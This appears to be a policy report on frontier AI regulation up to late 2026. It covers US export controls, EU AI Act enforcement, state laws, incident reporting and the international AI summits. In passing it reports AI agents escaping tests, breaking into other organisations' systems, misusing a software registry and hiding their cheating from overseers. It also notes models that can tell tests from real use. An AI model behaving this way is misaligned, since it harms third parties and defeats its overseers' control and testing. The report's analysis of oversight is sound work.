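Under an ordinary licensing system, a developer must apply for permission before selling, an official can refuse it, selling without it brings a penalty, and published rules set out what applicants have to show and how to appeal.

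The Anthropic case only partly resembles licensing. The company had already released Fable 5, so the government's action was closer to a product recall than to the refusal of a licence. It showed that the government could and would take a model off the market. The GPT-5.6 case looks much more like licensing, because OpenAI showed the government its plans first, limited the launch when asked, and waited 12 days for permission to expand it.

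Neither case had the fourth feature. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the system "arbitrary", "post-hoc" and the worst version of a licensing regime. A drug company that wants to sell a new medicine knows what evidence the regulator expects and can challenge a refusal, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in June.

According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, the order did not create licensing, because the president cannot require permits without authority from Congress, the order does not claim any, and courts would quickly block an attempt to enforce a permit requirement. This is persuasive about the order itself, but the Commerce Department's power over exports comes from separate legislation, and the department used that power against Anthropic. This is also how the White House can call its testing programme voluntary. A company may decline to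 take part, but the government can still restrict its model through export controls. A developer could challenge those controls in court, but it would be suing the officials whose goodwill it needed for its next release.

The evidence supports Conner's description for June and July 2026, at least for models with strong cyber capabilities, but is weaker for the months since. The White House's request about Britain's institute shows that the White House still influenced who could see new models, but not that it decided whether companies could sell them. The administration is not publicly known to have blocked a general release since July, though the framework is secret, so a private request to delay one might never become known.

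Conner accepts that the government may sometimes need to stop a dangerous model, and that its action against Mythos may have been justified. He wants Congress to grant a temporary power to do so, with compulsory disclosure, court review and a possible congressional override. According to Transformer, Anthropic also thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases. The administration has already used this power, so its main dispute with Conner and Anthropic is about rules and accountability.

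David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objects to the power itself. He warned in June that restricting American models would abandon the strategy of winning the AI race through innovation, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Three weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which largely matched Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. A delay of two or three weeks to American models cannot have caused that, but it gives defenders little extra time if anyone can use a rival model with similar abilities.

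Kerry also sees a disadvantage for American exporters. The administration wants other countries to build on American AI, but in June it showed their governments and companies that Washington could cut off, without warning, a model they depended on. That gives them a reason to develop their own models or to choose a Chinese one they can download and keep.

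## Bodies and laws with the power to compel

In June 2026 the American government used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models off the market, because Congress had passed no law on dangerous AI models. The EU and a few American states have laws written for frontier developers, but these laws give officials very different powers.

A public body has legal authority over a developer if the developer faces a penalty for disobeying its orders. This authority can include the power to demand documents, test a model, restrict its sale or fine the developer. A body that can only demand documents will miss any danger that the developer missed. If it can also test models but can't restrict their sale, it may find the danger and still have to persuade the developer to act. Fines matter mostly because they help enforce the other powers.

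| Authority | Demand documents | Test a model | Restrict its sale | Fine the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, through its AI Office | Yes | Yes | Yes, within the EU | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California | Only the reports its law lists | No | No | Up to $1 million per violation, through the courts |
| New York, from 2027 | Only the reports its law lists | No | No | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
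| UK AI Security Institute | No | Only if the developer agrees | No | No |

### The EU AI Office and its rules

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, rather than a separate agency. Its officials can investigate a company, but the Commission decides whether to fine it. The Commission's members also manage trade and diplomacy with the United States, so fines carry political weight but are also exposed to political pressure.

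The EU AI Office is small for its job. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), while Britain's institute has more than 100 technical staff. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

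The AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market under its own name, wherever the company is based. As a rough test, the European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can produce language, images or video. The developer must keep technical documents ready for the AI Office, give other companies the information they need to build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data.

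A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. It can argue that the model is less capable than expected for that much computation. Unless the Commission accepts this argument, the developer must also test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of the basic duties but not from these four.

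The Act leaves the details of how to carry out these duties to a Code of Practice, which independent experts completed in July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still show the Commission another adequate way of meeting its duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, saying that the code went beyond the Act. Christoph notes that the Commission has promised signatories more trust, while other companies can expect more requests for information.

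### The powers that began in August 2026

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. If the AI Office suspects that a developer did not test a model's hacking ability rigorously enough, the Commission can demand the test records by a set date under Article 91 of the AI Act. If the records are insufficient, the office can test the model itself after consulting a board of member states. Article 92 also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to do the testing and request access to the model, including its source code.

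If the test raises a "serious and substantiated concern", the Commission can require new safeguards under Article 93. It can also tell the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before either step, the office may hold a "structured dialogue", in which the developer can offer commitments. The Commission can make these binding and close the case.

The Act calls most of these orders requests, but a developer that refuses one risks a fine. Article 101 sets the same maximum fine for withholding documents, denying access, ignoring a required measure and breaking the underlying rules. The maximum is 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that 3 per cent would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. For companies with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, which could be far more than 3 per cent of their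 turnover.

These powers have limits. A developer does not need the Commission's permission to release a model, and a recall applies only in the EU. The Commission must let the company respond before fining it, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

### Does the AI Act cover models still in testing?

AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests in the summer of 2026. The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points to a similar exclusion in the article that sets the scope of the whole law.

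In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, says experts disagree on how the office's powers apply to models in testing. He describes the Act as "product legislation", built around the point at which a company puts a product on the market. On this view, the Commission does not yet have authority over a model that has not reached the market, even if the model has already hacked into someone's systems.

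The Commission told Soares that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with its main training run. The text gives this view some support. Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. The duty to notify the Commission can also arise before training has finished, which would make little sense if the law applied only after release.

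The Commission's case is stronger when a company uses a model internally. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a company can place a model on the market by building it into its own AI system and putting that system into service. The exception for purely internal work does not cover models with systemic risk. A developer whose engineers rely on an unreleased frontier model every day may therefore already have duties under the Act. It is harder to argue that a company has put anything into service by running a test.

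The two readings differ most for a model that never goes on sale, such as the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. If OpenAI used that model only for research, then under the narrow reading the company did not have to give the EU a risk assessment or incident report for it. The Commission's reading better fits the purpose of a law on systemic risk, but the exemption is explicit, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

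### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, turned several voluntary practices into legal requirements. Companies that develop frontier models and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any catastrophic risks they have found from using their models internally. The attorney general can sue a company that breaks these rules.

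California's law applies to any company that has begun training a frontier model, so the state avoided the EU's argument over unreleased models. But California has less control than the EU over what companies do. It can punish a developer for ignoring the developer's own published framework, but it cannot reject the framework as too weak.

The law also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks. A company may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior about a substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The protection does not cover researchers who go to a newspaper or engineers with no responsibility for safety. Where a company has spread safety work over many jobs, it may be unclear who qualifies.

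New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. Like that law, the RAISE Act requires published frameworks and incident reports. It also creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. It has no whistleblower section, so employees depend on New York's general law against retaliation. Fischer and Presta (2026) report in *AI Goes Off Script* that the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, take effect at the beginning of 2027.

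Politicians in Washington have tried to override state AI laws. The Senate rejected a ban on them in 2025, and that December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge some of them in court. An executive order cannot override a state law by itself; that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. At the end of November 2026, Fischer and Presta still described California's law as in force and the other two as due to take effect on schedule.

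OpenAI called for binding national safety rules in September 2026, which Euronews described as a reversal in *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026). A national law could extend California's duties to every state or replace them with weaker ones, so a company's support for "national rules" does not show how strict it wants them to be.

### One break-in under each law

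Suppose a developer discovers at noon on 1 March 2027 that its agents have escaped a test and broken into another company's systems, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face in July 2026.

| Rules | Who must receive the report | Deadline | Would the break-in count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The AI Office | "Without undue delay" | Disputed |
| EU Code of Practice, for signatories | The AI Office | 6 March for a serious cybersecurity breach | Probably |
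| California's SB 53 | The Office of Emergency Services | 16 March | Probably not |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | State authorities | Noon on 4 March | Probably not |
| British law | Nobody | None | No general duty to report |

If the break-in put people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, California would require a report within 24 hours, by noon on 2 March.

The dispute in the EU is over what counts as a "serious incident". The Act's definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). Fischer and Presta say the Hugging Face break-in arguably caused none of these. The Commission has said that cybersecurity breaches count, but its guidance is not binding. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI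 Incident Reporting*, Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that the break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

California's definition is narrower. Most of its categories require death, injury or a catastrophe. One covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents spent days hiding their cheating in a test of hacking, not deception, so a lawyer could argue that this category applies. The lawyer would still have to prove the greater risk of catastrophe. According to Fischer and Presta, no break-in so far has clearly met the standard in any of the three states' laws.

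These AI laws put the duty on the developer, not on an outside tester or the victim. But the victim may have duties under other laws. If the agents had taken personal data, EU data protection rules would normally have given the company they attacked 72 hours to tell a regulator.

Without a clear duty to report incidents, companies have done so when it suited them. Fischer and Presta recount that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI has apologised for how it treated Australia. Google waited nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies, and did so only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it.

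### Enforcement so far

By late September 2026 the Commission had sent formal requests for information to more than 30 developers, according to Soares. The Commission asked how the companies secured their models, allowed outside testing and monitored models after release.

OpenAI and Anthropic also voluntarily handed over documents about the summer's break-ins. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described this as an investigation, but the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing to open them that month, though the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies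 (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Four months after its powers began, the Commission was publicly known to have used only its power to demand information.

The companies' reporting has been patchy. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in, but filed no formal report on an earlier incident in May, when its agents used RubyGems, a site that distributes software, without permission. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026) reports that RubyGems closed new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files. OpenAI said the agents were only trying to get internet access for harmless tasks. Independent researchers made the incident public in September. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI also did not report that its agents had turned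 a German-language website into a makeshift message board. Euractiv suggests that the company may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly.

A fine may take years, judging by the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X under that law in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later. A case against OpenAI that took as long would end in late 2028, by which time the company would have replaced the models involved several times. Christoph argues that the early platform cases made companies take the law more seriously well before any fine.

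California's attorney general enforces Senate Bill 53, but his case against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack relies on two general laws instead. This is consistent with Fischer and Presta's view that the attack did not clearly meet Senate Bill 53's definition of an incident.

### A regulator or an institute?

A regulator's main advantage is that it can penalise a company for refusing it access. When the White House asked developers to withhold new models from Britain's institute, the institute could only negotiate. In the same position, the Commission could threaten a developer with a fine or tell it to withdraw the model from the EU market. That would not guarantee access, since the developer would have to defy either Washington or Brussels and might choose Brussels.

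A regulator can also apply the same rules to every company. Meta did not sign the code but has the same legal duties in the EU as the companies that did, whereas Microsoft and Amazon, which did not sign the White House accord, made no promises under it. A careful developer has less reason to fear a law that its less careful rivals must also follow.

The EU's experience lends some support to the argument that engineers speak more freely to someone who cannot punish them. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office, and now faces possible proceedings over it. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that, according to the Commission, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but a company lawyer might still advise saying as little as possible. However, OpenAI had also disclosed the break-in publicly, so the Commission could have acted without its report.

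American aviation deals with this problem by separating the two jobs. Pilots can report mistakes in confidence to NASA, which has no power to punish them, while the Federal Aviation Administration enforces the rules. A government could divide AI oversight between an institute and a regulator in the same way.

The institute has also been more successful at hiring technical staff so far, but largely because of Britain's pay and urgent recruitment, which a regulator could copy. The AI Office can already bring in outside experts for its tests, though Christoph warns that very few people are qualified to assess frontier models. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the office has the powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and expertise.

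An institute can move faster because a warning needs less procedure than an order. Britain's institute tested Mythos quickly enough for ministers to warn businesses, whereas the Commission was still reading companies' replies more than four months after the Hugging Face break-in. Governments can also use legal power quickly, as the American export controls on Anthropic showed. The EU's procedure takes longer partly because it gives the company a chance to answer.

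The European Commission calls its technical dialogues with developers a "first tool of choice", so for now the AI Office works much like an institute with legal powers in reserve. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, doubts that the power to take a model off the market will prevent the next incident, because a developer can say it has fixed the problem or switched to a different model. He told Soares that regulators should check whether companies are keeping the promises they made in the code, and should specify what they could require after an incident, such as cutting a model's internet access until the developer has fixed the fault.

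## The international summits and what they produced

The EU can order a developer to withdraw a model, but only within the EU. Governments that want common rules have to negotiate them, and since November 2023 they have held four international AI summits, in Britain, South Korea, France and India.

A summit lasts a few days and has no staff afterwards, so it cannot test a model or check whether anyone kept a promise. Its advantage over a standing body is political. It gives officials and companies a deadline, and it lets leaders who rarely meet sign the same text. Ministers also want something to announce when they arrive, so a summit is a good occasion to found an institute. Shortly before the first summit, Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) predicted that the summit would not deliver a new international regulatory framework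 but could be an important first step.

Unlike a declaration, a lasting output such as an institute or a regular scientific report continues after the delegates have gone home.

| Summit | Countries that signed | Severe risks in the text | Main lasting outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28, plus the EU | Catastrophic harm from misuse or loss of control | Britain's institute and the International AI Safety Report |
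| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | 10 at leaders' level and 27 at ministers' level, plus the EU | Help with weapons, and models that evade human oversight | The International Network and a South Korean institute |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | 57, plus the European Commission | None by name | A platform for public-interest AI and an observatory on AI's energy use |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | 87, plus the EU | None | Voluntary platforms for sharing AI tools and examples |

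### Bletchley Park, November 2023

About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups attended the first summit. Countries including the United States, China and India agreed in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it. They were especially worried about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology. They agreed to study the risks of AI together and develop their own policies, but did not commit to any particular rule.

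On the second day of the Bletchley Park summit, a smaller group, without China, agreed that governments and companies would work together on testing new models before release. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists bolder ideas that participants put off until later summits. Some wanted to turn voluntary commitments into law. Others suggested treating a model as dangerous until its developer had proved it safe, so that it would have to pass through "gates" before release. Participants also discussed government testing during training, and an infallible off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure.

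The EU and California have since acted on the first idea through their own legislatures. None of the later summit declarations adopted the gates.

The summit had more effect on institutions. It gave the British government a deadline for deciding what its existing taskforce should become, and ministers launched the AI Safety Institute at the event.

### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit, where leaders met by video. The Australian government collected the summit's texts in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). They include the most specific account of severe risk from any of the summits. Ministers named two kinds of dangerous model: those that could give meaningful help to a non-state group seeking chemical or biological weapons, and those that could escape human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying themselves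 without permission.

The ministers also planned to identify thresholds at which such risks would be severe without safeguards and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. China signed neither the leaders' declaration nor the ministers' statement.

The leaders' statement of intent led to the International Network of institutes, and companies promised to publish safety frameworks. President Yoon Suk-yeol announced plans at the summit for a South Korean institute, as Asia Business Daily's *President Yoon* reported. The institute opened six months later.

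### Paris, February 2025

France and India chaired the third summit, the AI Action Summit, which drew participants from more than 100 countries. Its *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) covers access to AI, jobs, energy use and market concentration. The statement's short paragraph on "Trust and Safety" praises the two earlier summits and notes the voluntary commitments made there. The statement does not include the thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul.

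Press reports put the number of countries that signed at between 57 and 61. The French president's office published a list with 58 country entries, but Estonia appears twice, so the list names 57 countries.

The United States and Britain did not sign. The American government gave no official reason, but Vice-President JD Vance's speech left little doubt about its attitude. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago". His four main points, according to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), were that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, that AI had to be free of ideological bias, and that it should create jobs.

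Vance complained about EU laws on online platforms and data protection, and said America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments putting more pressure on its technology companies. The Washington Times (2025) quoted his best-known line, that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". According to DW, he also warned countries against buying cheap technology from authoritarian states. He left before the closing address, in which President Emmanuel Macron agreed with cutting red tape but defended regulation.

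Vance argued that restrictions would unfairly help companies that already dominate the market. This is a reasonable objection to data protection law, which imposes costs on small firms as well as large ones. It applies much less to rules for frontier models, because the thresholds in those rules exempt nearly every small company.

Britain's objection was almost the opposite. In a letter to a member of the House of Lords, the minister Baroness Twycross (2025) wrote that the government agreed with much of the declaration but thought it offered too little "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal adequately with harder questions about national security. Law Gazette summed up the British view of the text as "too wishy-washy".

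The complaint about security was accurate, since the statement contains nothing on cyber-attacks or weapons. But according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, found it hard to see what Britain disagreed with in the text. The law firm Pinsent Masons suggested that the refusal might have been a signal to markets and trade partners.

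Britain's explanation is also harder to accept because a year later it signed the New Delhi declaration, which is even vaguer about governance and security. The United States signed that one too. In Paris, Britain was therefore probably trying in part to avoid a public disagreement with the new American administration, although Downing Street said at the time that it did not know the American position.

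### New Delhi and Geneva

The declaration that countries endorsed at the AI Impact Summit (2026) has seven themes, including skills, science, energy efficiency and wider access to AI. It does not contain the words "safety" or "risk". In a section on "Secure and Trusted AI", the signatories recognise the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures". They also took note of several new projects, such as a shared collection of testing tools called the Trusted AI Commons, and described them as voluntary or non-binding.

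The United States, China, Russia, Ukraine, Israel and Iran could all sign the New Delhi Declaration because it requires so little of them. *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, on the Indian government's Vikaspedia portal, later put the total at 91 countries and organisations. Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reported that the summit also brought India a $200 billion business boost.

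Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Its motto is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, is in charge of carrying out the summit's aims. La Télé's *Sommet sur l’IA 2027 à Genève* (2026) puts the expected cost at about six million Swiss francs and reports that the government requires sponsors to have no influence. The Swiss minister Albert Rösti wants the summit to address developing countries' role in AI and to connect rule-making more closely with science and practical use, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

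### Did the summits abandon safety?

The Bletchley signatories looked forward to "future international AI Safety Summits", but no later host used that name. One reading of the change in name from "safety" to "action" and then "impact" is that governments pushed safety aside to compete for investment. *AI Action Summit* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) reported that discussion of risks was sidelined in Paris, and *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the defence think tank RUSI, found that the appetite for significant regulation seemed to have waned. Both France and India wanted to attract AI companies as hosts, which also fits this reading.

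The other reading is that the agenda had to widen because more countries were taking part. Most of the 87 countries that signed in New Delhi have no frontier developer and can do little about how OpenAI trains its models. They have more influence over whether their schools and hospitals can use AI. The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) likewise presents India's choice as widening the agenda to include development. Some ethicists also supported the change. In *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcomed the move away from a safety framing, although their title shows they were disappointed with the result.

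Development had also been a subject at Bletchley Park, where Britain and its partners announced £80 million for AI projects in Africa. Participants there already disagreed about which risks should come first.

Wider participation explains why the hosts added subjects, but not why severe risks disappeared from the agenda. The Seoul ministers' statement covered biological weapons, loss of control, digital skills and the needs of developing countries, and India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all signed it. A broad group of countries was therefore willing to accept a text on both safety and development.

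China did not sign in Seoul, and by 2025 the American government objected to the language of safety. Leaving that language out probably made it easier to get both countries to sign in New Delhi. Their signatures were a diplomatic gain, because China and the United States have most of the leading developers, but they committed the two governments to almost nothing on frontier risk.

The summits' declarations also give an incomplete picture of government policy, because some of the governments that attended moved away from safety less than the summits did. In the meantime, the institutes continued testing models and the EU's rules took effect.

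### The International AI Safety Report

At Bletchley Park, governments agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on what frontier models can do and the risks they pose. The British government commissioned it and chose Yoshua Bengio as chair. His mandate was to give governments shared evidence and leave policy decisions to them.

Bengio leads a writing group made up mostly of academics. An advisory panel nominated by about 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD comments on drafts, as do outside reviewers from universities, companies and civil society. The writers decide what to include, whereas governments approve the UN climate panel's main summaries line by line. Bengio's method is faster and gives ministers less chance to tone down a finding, but they can more easily ignore the result because they never formally agreed to it.

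The International AI Safety Report first appeared as an interim version for the Seoul summit. The first full edition followed in January 2025, just before the Paris summit. Two shorter updates came out that autumn because the subject was changing too quickly for a yearly report. The second full edition, with more than 100 contributors, appeared in February 2026, before the New Delhi summit. The United States had supported the first edition but declined to back the second.

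The 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that technical safeguards were improving but still had significant limitations. Developers had made it harder to get dangerous help from a model, but users could sometimes still get it by rephrasing a request or splitting it into harmless-looking steps. Models had also become better at telling a test from real use, so a test might miss a dangerous ability. The report recommended several layers of protection because any single one could fail. It also warned that safeguards are easier to remove from models with downloadable weights, and that a developer cannot recall such a model once it is public.

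Ten months later, Britain's institute reached much the same conclusion in its letter to the prime minister. The letter is weaker confirmation than one from an independent body would be, because the institute also provides the staff who support Bengio's report.

Some evidence suggests that governments use the report. In Seoul, leaders of ten countries and the EU said they intended to use such assessments to guide and align their policies. An expert group that advised California's governor cited the 2025 edition, and the state's legislators drew on the group's work when they wrote Senate Bill 53. Any influence the report had on the law was indirect, and many other sources also influenced it.

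The summits have made little use of the International AI Safety Report. Ministers at Seoul said they looked forward to the final version before the Paris summit, but neither the Paris nor the New Delhi declaration mentions it. The report has given officials a common reference, but there is little sign that it has persuaded any government to do something it did not already want to do.

### The G7 and the United Nations

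The G7, a group of seven large democracies, began its own work on AI, the Hiroshima AI Process, in 2023 under Japan's presidency. Shortly before the Bletchley summit, it produced principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers. Participants at the summit expected the code to become a baseline for the leading companies. Since 2025 the OECD has published companies' own accounts of how they apply it. A shared format makes these accounts easier to compare, but nobody checks them as a regulator or auditor would.

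The United Nations is slower but includes every country. In 2024 its members agreed to set up an independent scientific panel on AI and a regular "global dialogue" on governing it. The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, with the United States voting against. The first dialogue took place in Geneva that July and drew several thousand people from more than 170 countries. Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026) reports that Rösti, speaking for about 40 countries that work together on internet freedom, argued there for putting people at the centre of AI governance.

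The UN panel and Bengio's report partly duplicate each other. The panel has the stronger claim to speak for the world, while Bengio's team has more experience and concentrates on general-purpose models. Chan and Alden, of the foreign policy think tank LSE IDEAS, warn that the new UN mechanisms could lack substance. They also see a risk that the G7 and China will lead competing systems of rules, which would split technical standards. A company might then have to test the same model in two different ways, and governments would find it harder to compare results.

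### The Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of the largest economies, for 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) proposes four guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
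3. Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
4. AI is a force for good, and developers keep it out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the independent experts might work inside the AI companies, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Liam Byrne, the MP who questioned him, pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. An expert with full access may still be unable to tell the public what they found, so the second and third guardrails would need rules on publication as well as access.

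The first guardrail is the hardest to turn into a rule because nobody yet has a reliable test of whether people could regain control of a much more capable model. It is easier for officials to check whether a company reported an incident within three days. Britain's institute is due to publish its proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where Britain will take over the presidency.

The compact also has to start from what the G20 has agreed. In September 2026, under the American presidency, ministers of the G20 (2026) called on members to "preserve national sovereignty" in governing new technologies. They endorsed principles for promoting innovation and affirmed that consumers would decide through free competition which models best met their needs. Customers can judge whether a chatbot is useful, but they cannot know whether an unreleased model escaped its test environment. A year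 earlier, under the South African presidency, the G20's *Chair's Statement* (2025) had still paired AI's benefits with the need to reduce its risks.

Washington's position could change. Four weeks after the ministers' meeting, President Trump signed an accord in which American developers promised monitoring and outside audits, two ideas close to Burnham's. But those promises are voluntary and national. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) concludes that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. Britain has a respected institute but little economic leverage over either country.

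The timetable is also a difficulty, because G20 leaders will not meet under the British presidency until November 2027. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait that long, The Straits Times reported.

The British government is putting international agreement on AI ahead of a domestic law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). An agreement that covered every leading developer would be more useful than a law in one medium-sized country. But putting the agreement first lets the most reluctant G20 member delay British legislation. Britain would also be asking other governments to accept incident reporting and independent checks that its own law does not yet require.

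### Testing before release, from Bletchley to 2026

At the first summit, ten countries, the EU and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and xAI agreed to collaborate on testing the next generation of models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) states that tests for harmful capabilities "should be conducted before and after" release. Governments would see that models developed in their countries were evaluated by outsiders, and planned to share the results with other countries where those models would be available.

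The UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* called the agreement "ground-breaking". The agreement was worded more cautiously, with phrases such as "depending on their circumstances" and "where possible", and included no dates or penalties.

Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading companies had still not given the British institute access to their models before release. By the end of that year, the British and American institutes had jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but xAI had no testing agreement with the American institute until May 2026.

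| Part of the promise | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Governments build the capacity to test | Largely kept in Britain, partly in the United States, much less elsewhere |
| Outsiders test models before release | Kept for many leading models, but only while companies and governments allow it |
| Governments share results with other countries | Weakly kept; the American institute has reportedly stopped publishing its research |
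| Governments develop shared standards "in due course" | Begun; the International Network completed its first guidance for outside evaluators in July 2026 |

The promise helped make outside testing before release normal at several of the largest developers, which it was not in 2023. But it did not make testing dependable, since the British institute still went 17 days without new models. Britain and the United States had both supported the Bletchley agreement, but its text contained no way to settle a dispute between them.

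The British institute also tests models late in their development, when the company may already have used them internally for months. Some participants at Bletchley Park suggested testing during training, which would start sooner. A compact that promised only testing before release would miss part of the period when a model can do harm. It could still improve on the 2023 agreement if China signed it, since no Chinese company or government body took part in that agreement.
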